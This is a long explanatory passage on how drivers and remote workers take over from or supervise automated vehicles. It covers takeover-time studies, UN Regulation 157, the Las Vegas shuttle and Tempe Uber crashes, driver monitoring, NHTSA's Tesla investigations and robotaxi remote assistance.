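The car keeps driving during the 10 seconds. It may slow down but should not normally stop. The driver can take over at any point, including during the final braking. If nobody does, the system switches off once the car has stopped, and the driver cannot use it again until the engine is restarted.

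Drivers may not always have 10 seconds. After a severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply, the car may begin stopping immediately. The manufacturer has to declare which failures lead to this.

Nor can the request protect against an obstacle that appears suddenly. The regulation sets a minimum distance at which the car must reliably detect objects ahead, and the car covers that distance in much less than 10 seconds:

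| Speed | Minimum detection distance | Time to cover it | Distance covered in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 361 m |

At 130 km/h, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 130 metres. If the car detects a stationary car 150 metres ahead, it has 20 metres, or about half a second, to react before it must start braking. The automation therefore has to brake by itself, using full braking power if necessary. A takeover request is useful for problems that leave the driver some time to respond, such as fading lane markings or the loss of a backup sensor.

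### How long people take

Takeover time is the interval between a takeover request or critical event and the person's first control action. The largest collection of measurements is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. In every study, people rode with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, then responded by steering, braking or pressing a button.

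The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The shortest times came from simple tasks such as braking for a conspicuous red stop sign, and the longest from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much these averages varied, not how much individual drivers differed.

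Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but few studies were available for each comparison. They also calculated correlations across all studies and fitted a statistical model that estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. All three methods identified the same main influences.

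The model's baseline is an urgent situation at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, no other road users to consider and a driver busy with a visual task that does not involve holding anything. Changing one factor at a time gives these averages:

| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
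| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has to consider other road users | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model. Holding a device lengthens the time by a factor of 1.26, the presence of other road users by 1.20 and a silent request by 1.24. Together they raise it from 2.15 seconds to about 4.0 seconds, although the model was not used to test whether these factors make each other worse.

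In the direct comparisons, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task with free hands added only 0.29 seconds. Moving the arms from the device to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. The UN rule about displays does not cover this problem, because it requires a film to be suspended on the car's own screen but not on the driver's phone.

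Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to either audible or vibrating requests than to purely visual ones, though few studies made these comparisons. A driver reading a book can easily miss a light on the dashboard. The UN requirement to add sound or vibration from the start fits this evidence well.

People also responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the overall average probably understates how long a driver who has not had a request for months would take to respond.

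Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, including six earlier reviews. They likewise found no single takeover time that fits every situation. Zhang's analysis was one of the six, so the two reviews are not independent, but the individual experiments that Liang and colleagues list point in the same direction:

- In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation made little difference in light traffic, where the average was 2.76 seconds.
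- In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.88 seconds when the request also vibrated. The gain is much smaller than the 1.41 seconds in Zhang's comparisons.

The evidence on age is mixed. A 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues found that, after reading, older drivers needed 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61 seconds, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect and suggest that older people may compensate by responding promptly even when they don't have to.

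Drivers appear to take over faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road and expect to intervene, so we can infer little from this average about how quickly a Level 3 customer who is answering email would respond.

### Why more time makes people slower and safer

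The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the limit of its system. People usually take longer to respond when the budget is longer, by an average of 1.35 seconds in Zhang's direct comparisons.

If the situation allows, people check the mirrors, move the seat and put down what they are holding before they steer or brake, so a slower response with a long time budget does not mean that the extra time makes drivers worse. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they think they need to. An average measured with a long time budget reflects both.

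Three of the experiments in Liang and colleagues' review show how the extra time is divided. Gold and colleagues tested drivers at 120 km/h in 2013, Shahini and colleagues at 64 km/h in 2023, and Wu and colleagues at 60 km/h in 2024.

| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2013 | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold, 2013 | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini, 2023 | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
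| Shahini, 2023 | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| Shahini, 2023 | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu, 2024 | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu, 2024 | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu, 2024 | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu, 2024 | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Takeover time rises much less than the time budget, so drivers with a longer budget have more time left to brake gently or find a gap. In Wu's experiment, raising the budget from 3 to 7 seconds lengthened the average response by 0.91 seconds but more than quadrupled the time remaining. But takeover time fell again at 15 seconds, and in a 2022 experiment by Huang and Pitts it barely changed between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds.

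When the time budget is very long, drivers who see nothing wrong may take the early request for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues describe a qualitative pattern, an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the time the driver needs and worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. The experiments do not show where the decline begins, and their recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

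Part of that range comes from studies defining success differently. Wan and Wu tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds in 2018, looking for a takeover that was both safe and efficient, and found 10 seconds acceptable. When Yin and Pan asked older people for their preference in 2020, they chose 45 seconds over 15.

Across the experiments with usable figures, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budget was on average 6.00 seconds longer. That puts the budget at about 8.7 seconds, a little less than the 10 seconds in the UN regulation. In many experiments, a driver who misses the deadline hits an obstacle. Under the regulation, the car begins to stop by itself, so a late response is much less dangerous as long as the automation still works.

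Liang and colleagues favour time budgets that adapt to the driver, with the car predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. A car could request a takeover earlier if its driver is holding a tablet in heavy traffic. This suits an exit known kilometres ahead. The car cannot make an earlier request for roadworks it has only just detected, but it can gain time by slowing down. Roadworks 300 metres away are 8.3 seconds ahead at 130 km/h and 13.5 seconds ahead at 80 km/h.

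### What a fast response leaves out

A driver can take over quickly but badly, so judging takeovers by time alone can favor the worse one. Suppose a car in the middle lane issues a takeover request because roadworks block the way ahead. One driver grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerves left without seeing the motorcyclist there. Another spends 3.5 seconds checking the road ahead and the mirrors, then slows down and changes lanes smoothly.

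Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time to take over or a high mental workload reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 7 seconds to take over still had poor awareness of the situation around them.

Measured takeover time depends on how researchers define the end of a takeover. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues instead measure until the driver's first conscious input, because the time people take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between scenarios and the movement may be mostly reflex. Researchers usually identify the first conscious input by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent of the way.

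That is a better definition, but the measurement doesn't fully capture it. A startled driver who jerks the wheel by 5 degrees passes the same test as one who has understood the scene and begun to steer around the obstacle. To tell them apart, researchers need measures of what follows, such as how close the car came to a collision, how hard it braked and whether it stayed in its lane. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes and no generally accepted standard, which makes it hard to compare "good" takeovers across experiments.

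The UN attention check has a similar limit, because it establishes where the driver is looking but no cabin camera can confirm what the driver has understood. A driver can look at the road for a moment without noticing that the car ahead is braking. The check is still an improvement on a sensor that detects only hands, since it prevents the car from handing over to someone who touches the wheel while reading.

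### The slow drivers behind the average

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take much longer. The time budget has to be long enough for the slowest drivers, and the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long they need.

Older drivers in the 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common skewed curve, about 8 percent would need more than 7 seconds and 1.2 percent more than 10 seconds. A symmetrical bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put only 0.1 percent beyond 10 seconds, a twelfth as many. The published average and standard deviation are not enough to determine which curve is right.

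Conditions that increase the average takeover time also tend to make takeover times vary more between drivers. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times. A handheld phone that adds a second to the average may therefore add several seconds for the slowest drivers.

Average takeover times leave out the people who never respond. If 19 of 20 participants take over after 2.7 seconds on average and the last one does nothing until the simulated crash, the reported average is still 2.7 seconds. A small study may also, by chance, include no such person. If all 20 participants respond in time, the result is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of 14 percent. Even if all 4,556 participants in Zhang's collection had each taken over successfully once, a failure rate of 1 in 1,500 would remain possible.

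Simulators add further uncertainty, since nearly all the studies used one and only five took place in a real car. People in a simulator may react more slowly than on the road because they know a crash cannot hurt them, or faster because they know researchers are watching and something is likely to happen. Few experiments test someone who has fallen asleep after an hour of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their analysis cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of crashes or to recommend a safe time budget. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, since a handheld device probably slows people on the road as well, even if the exact delay differs.

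Cars in service could supply the missing data. The recorder that the UN regulation requires logs each takeover request and its cause, how the driver took over, and whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre. Its timestamps have a resolution of one second, which is too coarse to compare two warning sounds but fine enough to count drivers who took longer than 8 seconds or never responded. National law determines who may see these records.

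### A controller out of reach in Las Vegas

Most takeover experiments give the person a wheel and pedals. The person responsible for a small driverless shuttle in Las Vegas had neither, and the device that replaced these controls was in a storage compartment.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes the case. On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers, the shuttle had seven passengers and an attendant on board when it turned into a street where a delivery lorry was reversing into an alley. Its sensors detected the lorry at 45 metres. The shuttle was programmed to stop 3 metres from any obstacle, and it began to slow down at 30 metres.

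When the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the lorry and moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. The lorry kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at its driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's right front tyre hit it. Nobody was injured and the damage was minor.

The emergency stop worked as designed, switching off the motor, applying the brakes and turning on the hazard lights. It could not help because the shuttle was already stopping and the lorry was still moving. The attendant needed to sound the horn or move the shuttle, but both required a handheld controller, which he did not fetch from an enclosed space at one end of the cabin.

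Eleven seconds is about four times the average takeover time in Zhang's collection. An attendant already holding the controller could very probably have sounded the horn in that time. It is less certain that he could have moved the shuttle safely, because he would first have had to check the road behind it and switch to manual mode. The manufacturer's staff in France could watch the shuttle's cameras but did not drive it remotely because the network delay made that unsafe.

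The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance. Land Line's *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash* quotes the part of the official finding about his reversing and this assumption. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision Between Self-Driving Shuttle* (2019) reports that investigators also cited the attendant's "lack of easy access" to the controller. The attendant's employer, Keolis, then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

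The new rule cost almost nothing and could have been introduced before the crash, since Keolis had tested the shuttle for three weeks. A test requiring the attendant to sound the horn at an unexpected moment would have exposed the problem on the first attempt.

### Level 3 cars in 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which suited traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

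The first Level 3 cars to reach customers were expensive saloons. Honda leased a small number of Legends in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW offered a comparable system in the 7 Series from 2024. Buyers in late 2026 may not be able to order all of these systems, because a manufacturer can drop the option from a newer version of a model or offer it in only some countries.

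Approval under the regulation is only one step towards legal use. Great Britain keeps its own list of self-driving vehicles, which the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* treats separately from UN approval.

The route to approval may soon change, because a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new UN rules for automated driving. The manufacturer of a future Level 3 car may then have to show in its safety case that drivers can take over in the time the car gives them.

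## Supervising a system that is already driving

A Level 2 driver, or a safety operator in a test vehicle, has to notice without any prompt that the automation is making a mistake, decide that it won't correct itself, and act in time, whereas a Level 3 driver can wait for a takeover request. Most trips require no correction, so supervisors get little practice at intervening.

### Hard interventions and little practice

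The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft long before it reached cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest, to people. When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than ordinary operation.

Skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few well-timed actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would never acquire. Motorists who learn to drive in cars that do most of the steering could likewise lack manual driving skills.

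Supervisors also lack up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge, but a driver whose car begins to drift towards a barrier has a second or two to take over.

Bainbridge called it impossible for a supervisor to check each of a computer's decisions as it happens if the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors. This applies only partly to driving, because a supervisor who cannot follow a planner's calculations at 100 km/h can still see a pedestrian by looking ahead.

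In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. She argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

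### How supervision breaks down

Attention declines when little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for rare events beyond about half an hour. A motorway offers more to look at than the displays in those experiments, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. But a Level 2 driver is watching for the car to make a mistake, which may not happen for months.

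Complacency is checking a system too little because it has worked well so far. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Better automation can therefore cause more crashes. In a hypothetical example, a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses 1 percent of them, causing one crash every 100,000 kilometres. Engineers then make errors ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses 20 percent. The car now crashes every 50,000 kilometres, twice as often. Better automation reduces crashes only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls.

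Situation awareness is knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will probably happen next. Drivers build it by steering, braking and checking mirrors, and can lose it when the car does this work. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises earlier studies of hands-off Level 2 driving, in which drivers' gaze wandered more and they looked less at the centre of the road and less often at areas that mattered for safety.

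Mode confusion occurs when the driver is wrong about which functions are active. Researchers have observed people in Level 2 cars who believed the automation was on when it was off. For example, a driver might touch the brake and switch off both speed control and automated steering, but think only the speed control is off. The car would then drift out of its lane on the next bend while the driver waits for it to steer. A clear signal that the automated steering is off would help this driver more than looking at the road more often.

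### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

A camera that made people look back at the road would solve most of the problem if supervision failed only because they looked away. Victor and colleagues tested drivers who were looking ahead (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018).

In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers used a car whose automation worked very reliably but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

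Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers must also understand that they need to act. After the car had handled everything for half an hour, the drivers who crashed apparently expected it to handle the obstacle too.

Waiting for the car to act is dangerous because the driver cannot easily tell a late response from no response until little time remains. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared for stationary traffic. It would start braking about 129 metres away. A driver braking as hard as the road allows, at 8 metres per second squared, needs 48 metres to stop. The car covers the 81 metres in between in 2.9 seconds, and in that time the driver must notice that the car has not started braking, decide to intervene and press the pedal.

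The 28 percent is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads. With 76 drivers, the result is compatible with a true share of about 19 to 39 percent. The figure also combines the two objects, and a driver might reasonably choose to hit a garbage bag instead of swerving. The experiment shows more convincingly that reminders can direct drivers' eyes and hands as intended and still fail to prevent a crash.

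A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), supports this distinction. It compared how people responded to hazards when driving and when supervising the car. Supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on when people first looked at a pedestrian who might step into the road. The one significant difference appeared when the pedestrian did not step out, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to occur mainly between seeing the hazard and acting on it, although the study may have missed small differences in gaze.

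### The Tempe crash

In Tempe, by contrast, the safety operator supervising the system sat alone in the driver's seat and was looking away. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in modified Volvo XC90 SUVs. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk.

The system's own data allowed NTSB to reconstruct the last seconds:

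| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system predicts will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
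| 1.5 s | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | The system detects a bicycle directly in its path, can no longer steer around it, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |

The vehicle was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

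The sensors had no reported faults. Each time the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. The system also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered them.

Uber had programmed the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause hard, unnecessary braking. The suppression applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but no alert sounded. Afterwards, the system braked if it could still avoid the crash within its limits. Otherwise, it slowed gently and sounded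 an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The limit on how fast braking could build up may have mattered more than the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the vehicle was about 22 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. If it had started braking at once, but within the build-up limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the system brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

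The Volvo also had its own forward collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the company that sold the system. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber later solved both technical problems and kept Volvo's system on during tests.

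That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the vehicle was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its records contained no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

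According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and begin responding. That estimate is cautious. The vehicle needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph, so even a fairly late response could have prevented the collision.

The investigators attributed her distraction to complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her plenty of reason to trust the system. But the show was already playing, against company rules, before the vehicle reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive.

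Uber could have found out earlier that some operators were not watching the road. Every test vehicle had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, mostly after someone reported a possible violation. It had also stopped assigning a second person to each vehicle about five months before the crash. The system's designers relied on the operator to brake during the second when the system suppressed its own braking, but the company did little to check whether operators were paying attention.

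### How a car checks its driver

Driver monitoring is meant to detect this kind of inattention while the car is moving. In the older method, a sensor in the steering system measures the slight torque that a resting hand applies to the wheel. If the sensor detects none within a set time, the car asks the driver to hold or nudge the wheel. The sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking.

A torque check can also cause drivers to switch off the automation by accident. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), one driver found it hard to show Tesla's Autopilot that their hands were on the wheel without disengaging it. The driver has to nudge the wheel hard enough to prevent another warning, but not so hard that the system treats the nudge as an override. A driver who doesn't realize they have overridden the system may then take their hands off the wheel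 when the car is no longer steering itself.

The newer method uses a camera, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and measures how long they stay off the road. A system might allow a two-second look at a mirror but warn the driver after three seconds of looking down.

If the driver does not respond, the warnings usually escalate, much as they do after a takeover request, and the car may eventually stop. A lockout then disables the automation for the rest of the trip or longer, which gives the driver a reason to respond sooner next time.

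Some systems switch themselves off at the end of the sequence. Another driver in the same interviews forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car beeped and prompted the driver to take over. Switching off returns control to someone the system has just detected as inattentive. If the driver still does not respond, a controlled stop is safer, although a stopped car brings the risks described earlier for minimal risk manoeuvres.

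A gaze monitor would probably have helped in Tempe. In the last three minutes, seven of the operator's glances at the console lasted at least three seconds, so a three-second limit would have triggered repeated alerts. During her final look down, the alert would have sounded about three seconds before impact, leaving roughly 1.9 seconds to look up, recognise the woman and brake fully. That is very little time, but the earlier alerts could have made her put the phone away or led a supervisor to end the test.

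### Attention or compliance

The strongest evidence for monitoring is that it improves the behaviour it measures. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. This helps because a driver looking at a phone is likely to miss a hazard. But the 21 crashes show that a driver can satisfy every check and still expect the car to brake.

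Monitoring should therefore help most with crashes like the one in Tempe and much less with those on the test track. It could also make drivers more complacent if they take the lack of a warning as a sign that they are supervising properly. The experiments compare responses to staged hazards, so they do not show how many crashes monitoring prevents on public roads.

*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings* considers a warning sound that guides the driver's attention towards the hazard, which could work better than a general reminder to watch the road. However, the car has to detect the hazard before it can warn the driver, and supervision is most needed when the car has missed something. If the car has detected the hazard, automatic braking may be a better use of the remaining second than a sound.

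Some researchers propose reversing the roles, so that the person drives while a camera watches for distraction, and the automation takes control only when the driver looks away for too long. This keeps the person in practice and leaves the monitoring to a computer, which can do it for hours without tiring. Drivers may still learn to rely on the backup. One design tries to reduce this by not announcing when the backup is active, but drivers may then be unsure whether they or the automation is steering.

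### What the US regulator has found about Tesla

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system. It relies on cameras, and fog, dust and low sun can obscure their view. The system is supposed to detect these conditions and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating these warnings in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2026 it widened the investigation to more than 3.2 million vehicles. According to CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (2026), the agency found evidence that the system can fail to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, even after a software update. In some crashes the driver received no timely warning, and in some incidents FSD either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

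A supervising driver can see fog but not how much of the road the car's cameras still detect. If the car keeps steering smoothly and shows no warning, the driver may assume the cameras still detect enough, and a warning may then come too late for the driver to act.

Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes and had moved from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. This means the agency has enough information to suspect a significant safety problem, but not that it has established a defect or ordered a recall.

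A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million FSD-equipped vehicles and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. An article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, republished by Sina Auto (2026), cites 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Even an attentive driver may find such an error hard to catch, because until shortly before the junction, a car that will brake late looks the same as one that will not brake at all.

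NHTSA had examined driver monitoring more directly in an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older system. Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings for inattentive drivers, and in April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the change was adequate.

In June 2026, NHTSA also began investigating a Model 3 that struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) describes the car as using an automated driving feature at high speed. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) says only that the car was reportedly using driver assistance. The case can't count as evidence about supervision until an investigation establishes what the system and the driver each did.

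The agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. This count is not a crash rate, and it excludes cases in which drivers intervened successfully.

### Do trained operators prevent crashes?

Developers can reply that a careless customer's behaviour is weak evidence of what a trained employee can do. Safety operators know they are testing an unfinished system, can practise emergencies, and can lose their jobs for using a phone. They also work set hours with required breaks, and a supervisor can watch them for signs of inattention.

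Uber's record gives this reply some support. Excluding the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode from September 2016 to March 2018. In 33, another vehicle struck the test vehicle, usually from behind. In two more, pedestrians vandalised a stationary test vehicle. The test vehicle struck something in only two cases. In one, it hit a bent bollard. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, but may well have prevented a worse collision.

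The test fleet had also travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times with software that could not reliably predict where a jaywalking pedestrian would go. Operators probably intervened successfully in some encounters with jaywalkers, but NTSB does not report how many. A low number of collisions is not enough to determine how many the operators prevented, because the automation might have avoided some of them anyway. A count of takeovers would not be enough either, because operators also take over when the system would have handled the situation safely. To estimate how many collisions operators prevented, developers have to simulate what the vehicle would have done without each takeover.

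The Tempe crash happened even though the operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including closed-course exercises with moving dummies. Uber had also given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. A vehicle at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance to stop, which gives a distracted operator more time to recover. The NTSB judged that the changes began to address the problem, but gave no figures on whether operators then caught more errors. Trained supervision plausibly works, but it depends on the employer continuously checking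 that operators do what they learned.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when supervision fails, responsibility often falls on a human who had limited control over the automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, as a "moral crumple zone", absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and draws attention away from those who designed and managed it.

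Her first detailed example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators wrongly inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. The operators did make the accident worse, but largely because the information they got from the plant was wrong.

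Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, but it fits her argument less well. The operator had a clear view and a working brake pedal, and she could have stopped the vehicle if she had been watching. She is rightly held responsible for streaming a show, but she had no control over the decisions to suppress emergency braking, switch off Volvo's system, remove the second operator and leave the camera recordings unwatched.

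NTSB spread responsibility more widely than the concept would predict. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. All six of its recommendations went to organisations. The criminal case is closer to Elish's prediction. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

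One way to judge the operator's share of the blame is to ask whether someone else would have prevented the death. A more careful operator probably would have. But Uber had checked only occasionally and had already caught 18 operators using phones, so over enough trips someone was likely to be looking down when the software failed. Punishing the operator may deter others from watching television at the wheel, but it offers no protection when a driver is watching the road and expects the car to brake.

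## Remote assistance and remote driving

A robotaxi in regular service has no safety operator on board. When its software cannot determine how to proceed, the car sends a request over the mobile network to a worker in an office, who may be on another continent. The worker usually provides only guidance, which is called remote assistance. Less often, the worker takes over the driving, and this is known as remote driving.

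The most detailed public account of remote assistance and remote driving comes from letters that Aurora (2026) and six other companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. He had asked what their remote workers do, where they are located and how often the vehicles need their help.

### One request, from the car to the worker and back

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a hotel entrance where cones block the lane it needs. At Motional, a robotaxi developer whose remote workers are in Las Vegas, the car stops and sends a worker a request with its plan. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around the blocked area. Motional's workers see only what the car's outside cameras and sensors show. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, workers also hear audio from the car's microphones and see the car's next planned move.

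At Waymo, software assigns each request to a free worker who has passed a test for that type of request. Some requests only involve checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter, which gives no more exact figure. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and in most cases it resolves the question before the worker replies. The worker then returns to a pool to await a request from another car.

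This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem of the Level 2 driver, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving well. But it also means nobody is watching when the car makes a mistake it does not detect. The Uber vehicle in Tempe detected the emergency far too late for a remote worker to have responded.

Some cars request remote assistance as an extra check while they could still proceed alone, while others stop before sending a request. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A car that waits in a traffic lane depends much more on a quick reply.

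### Whether the car can reject the advice

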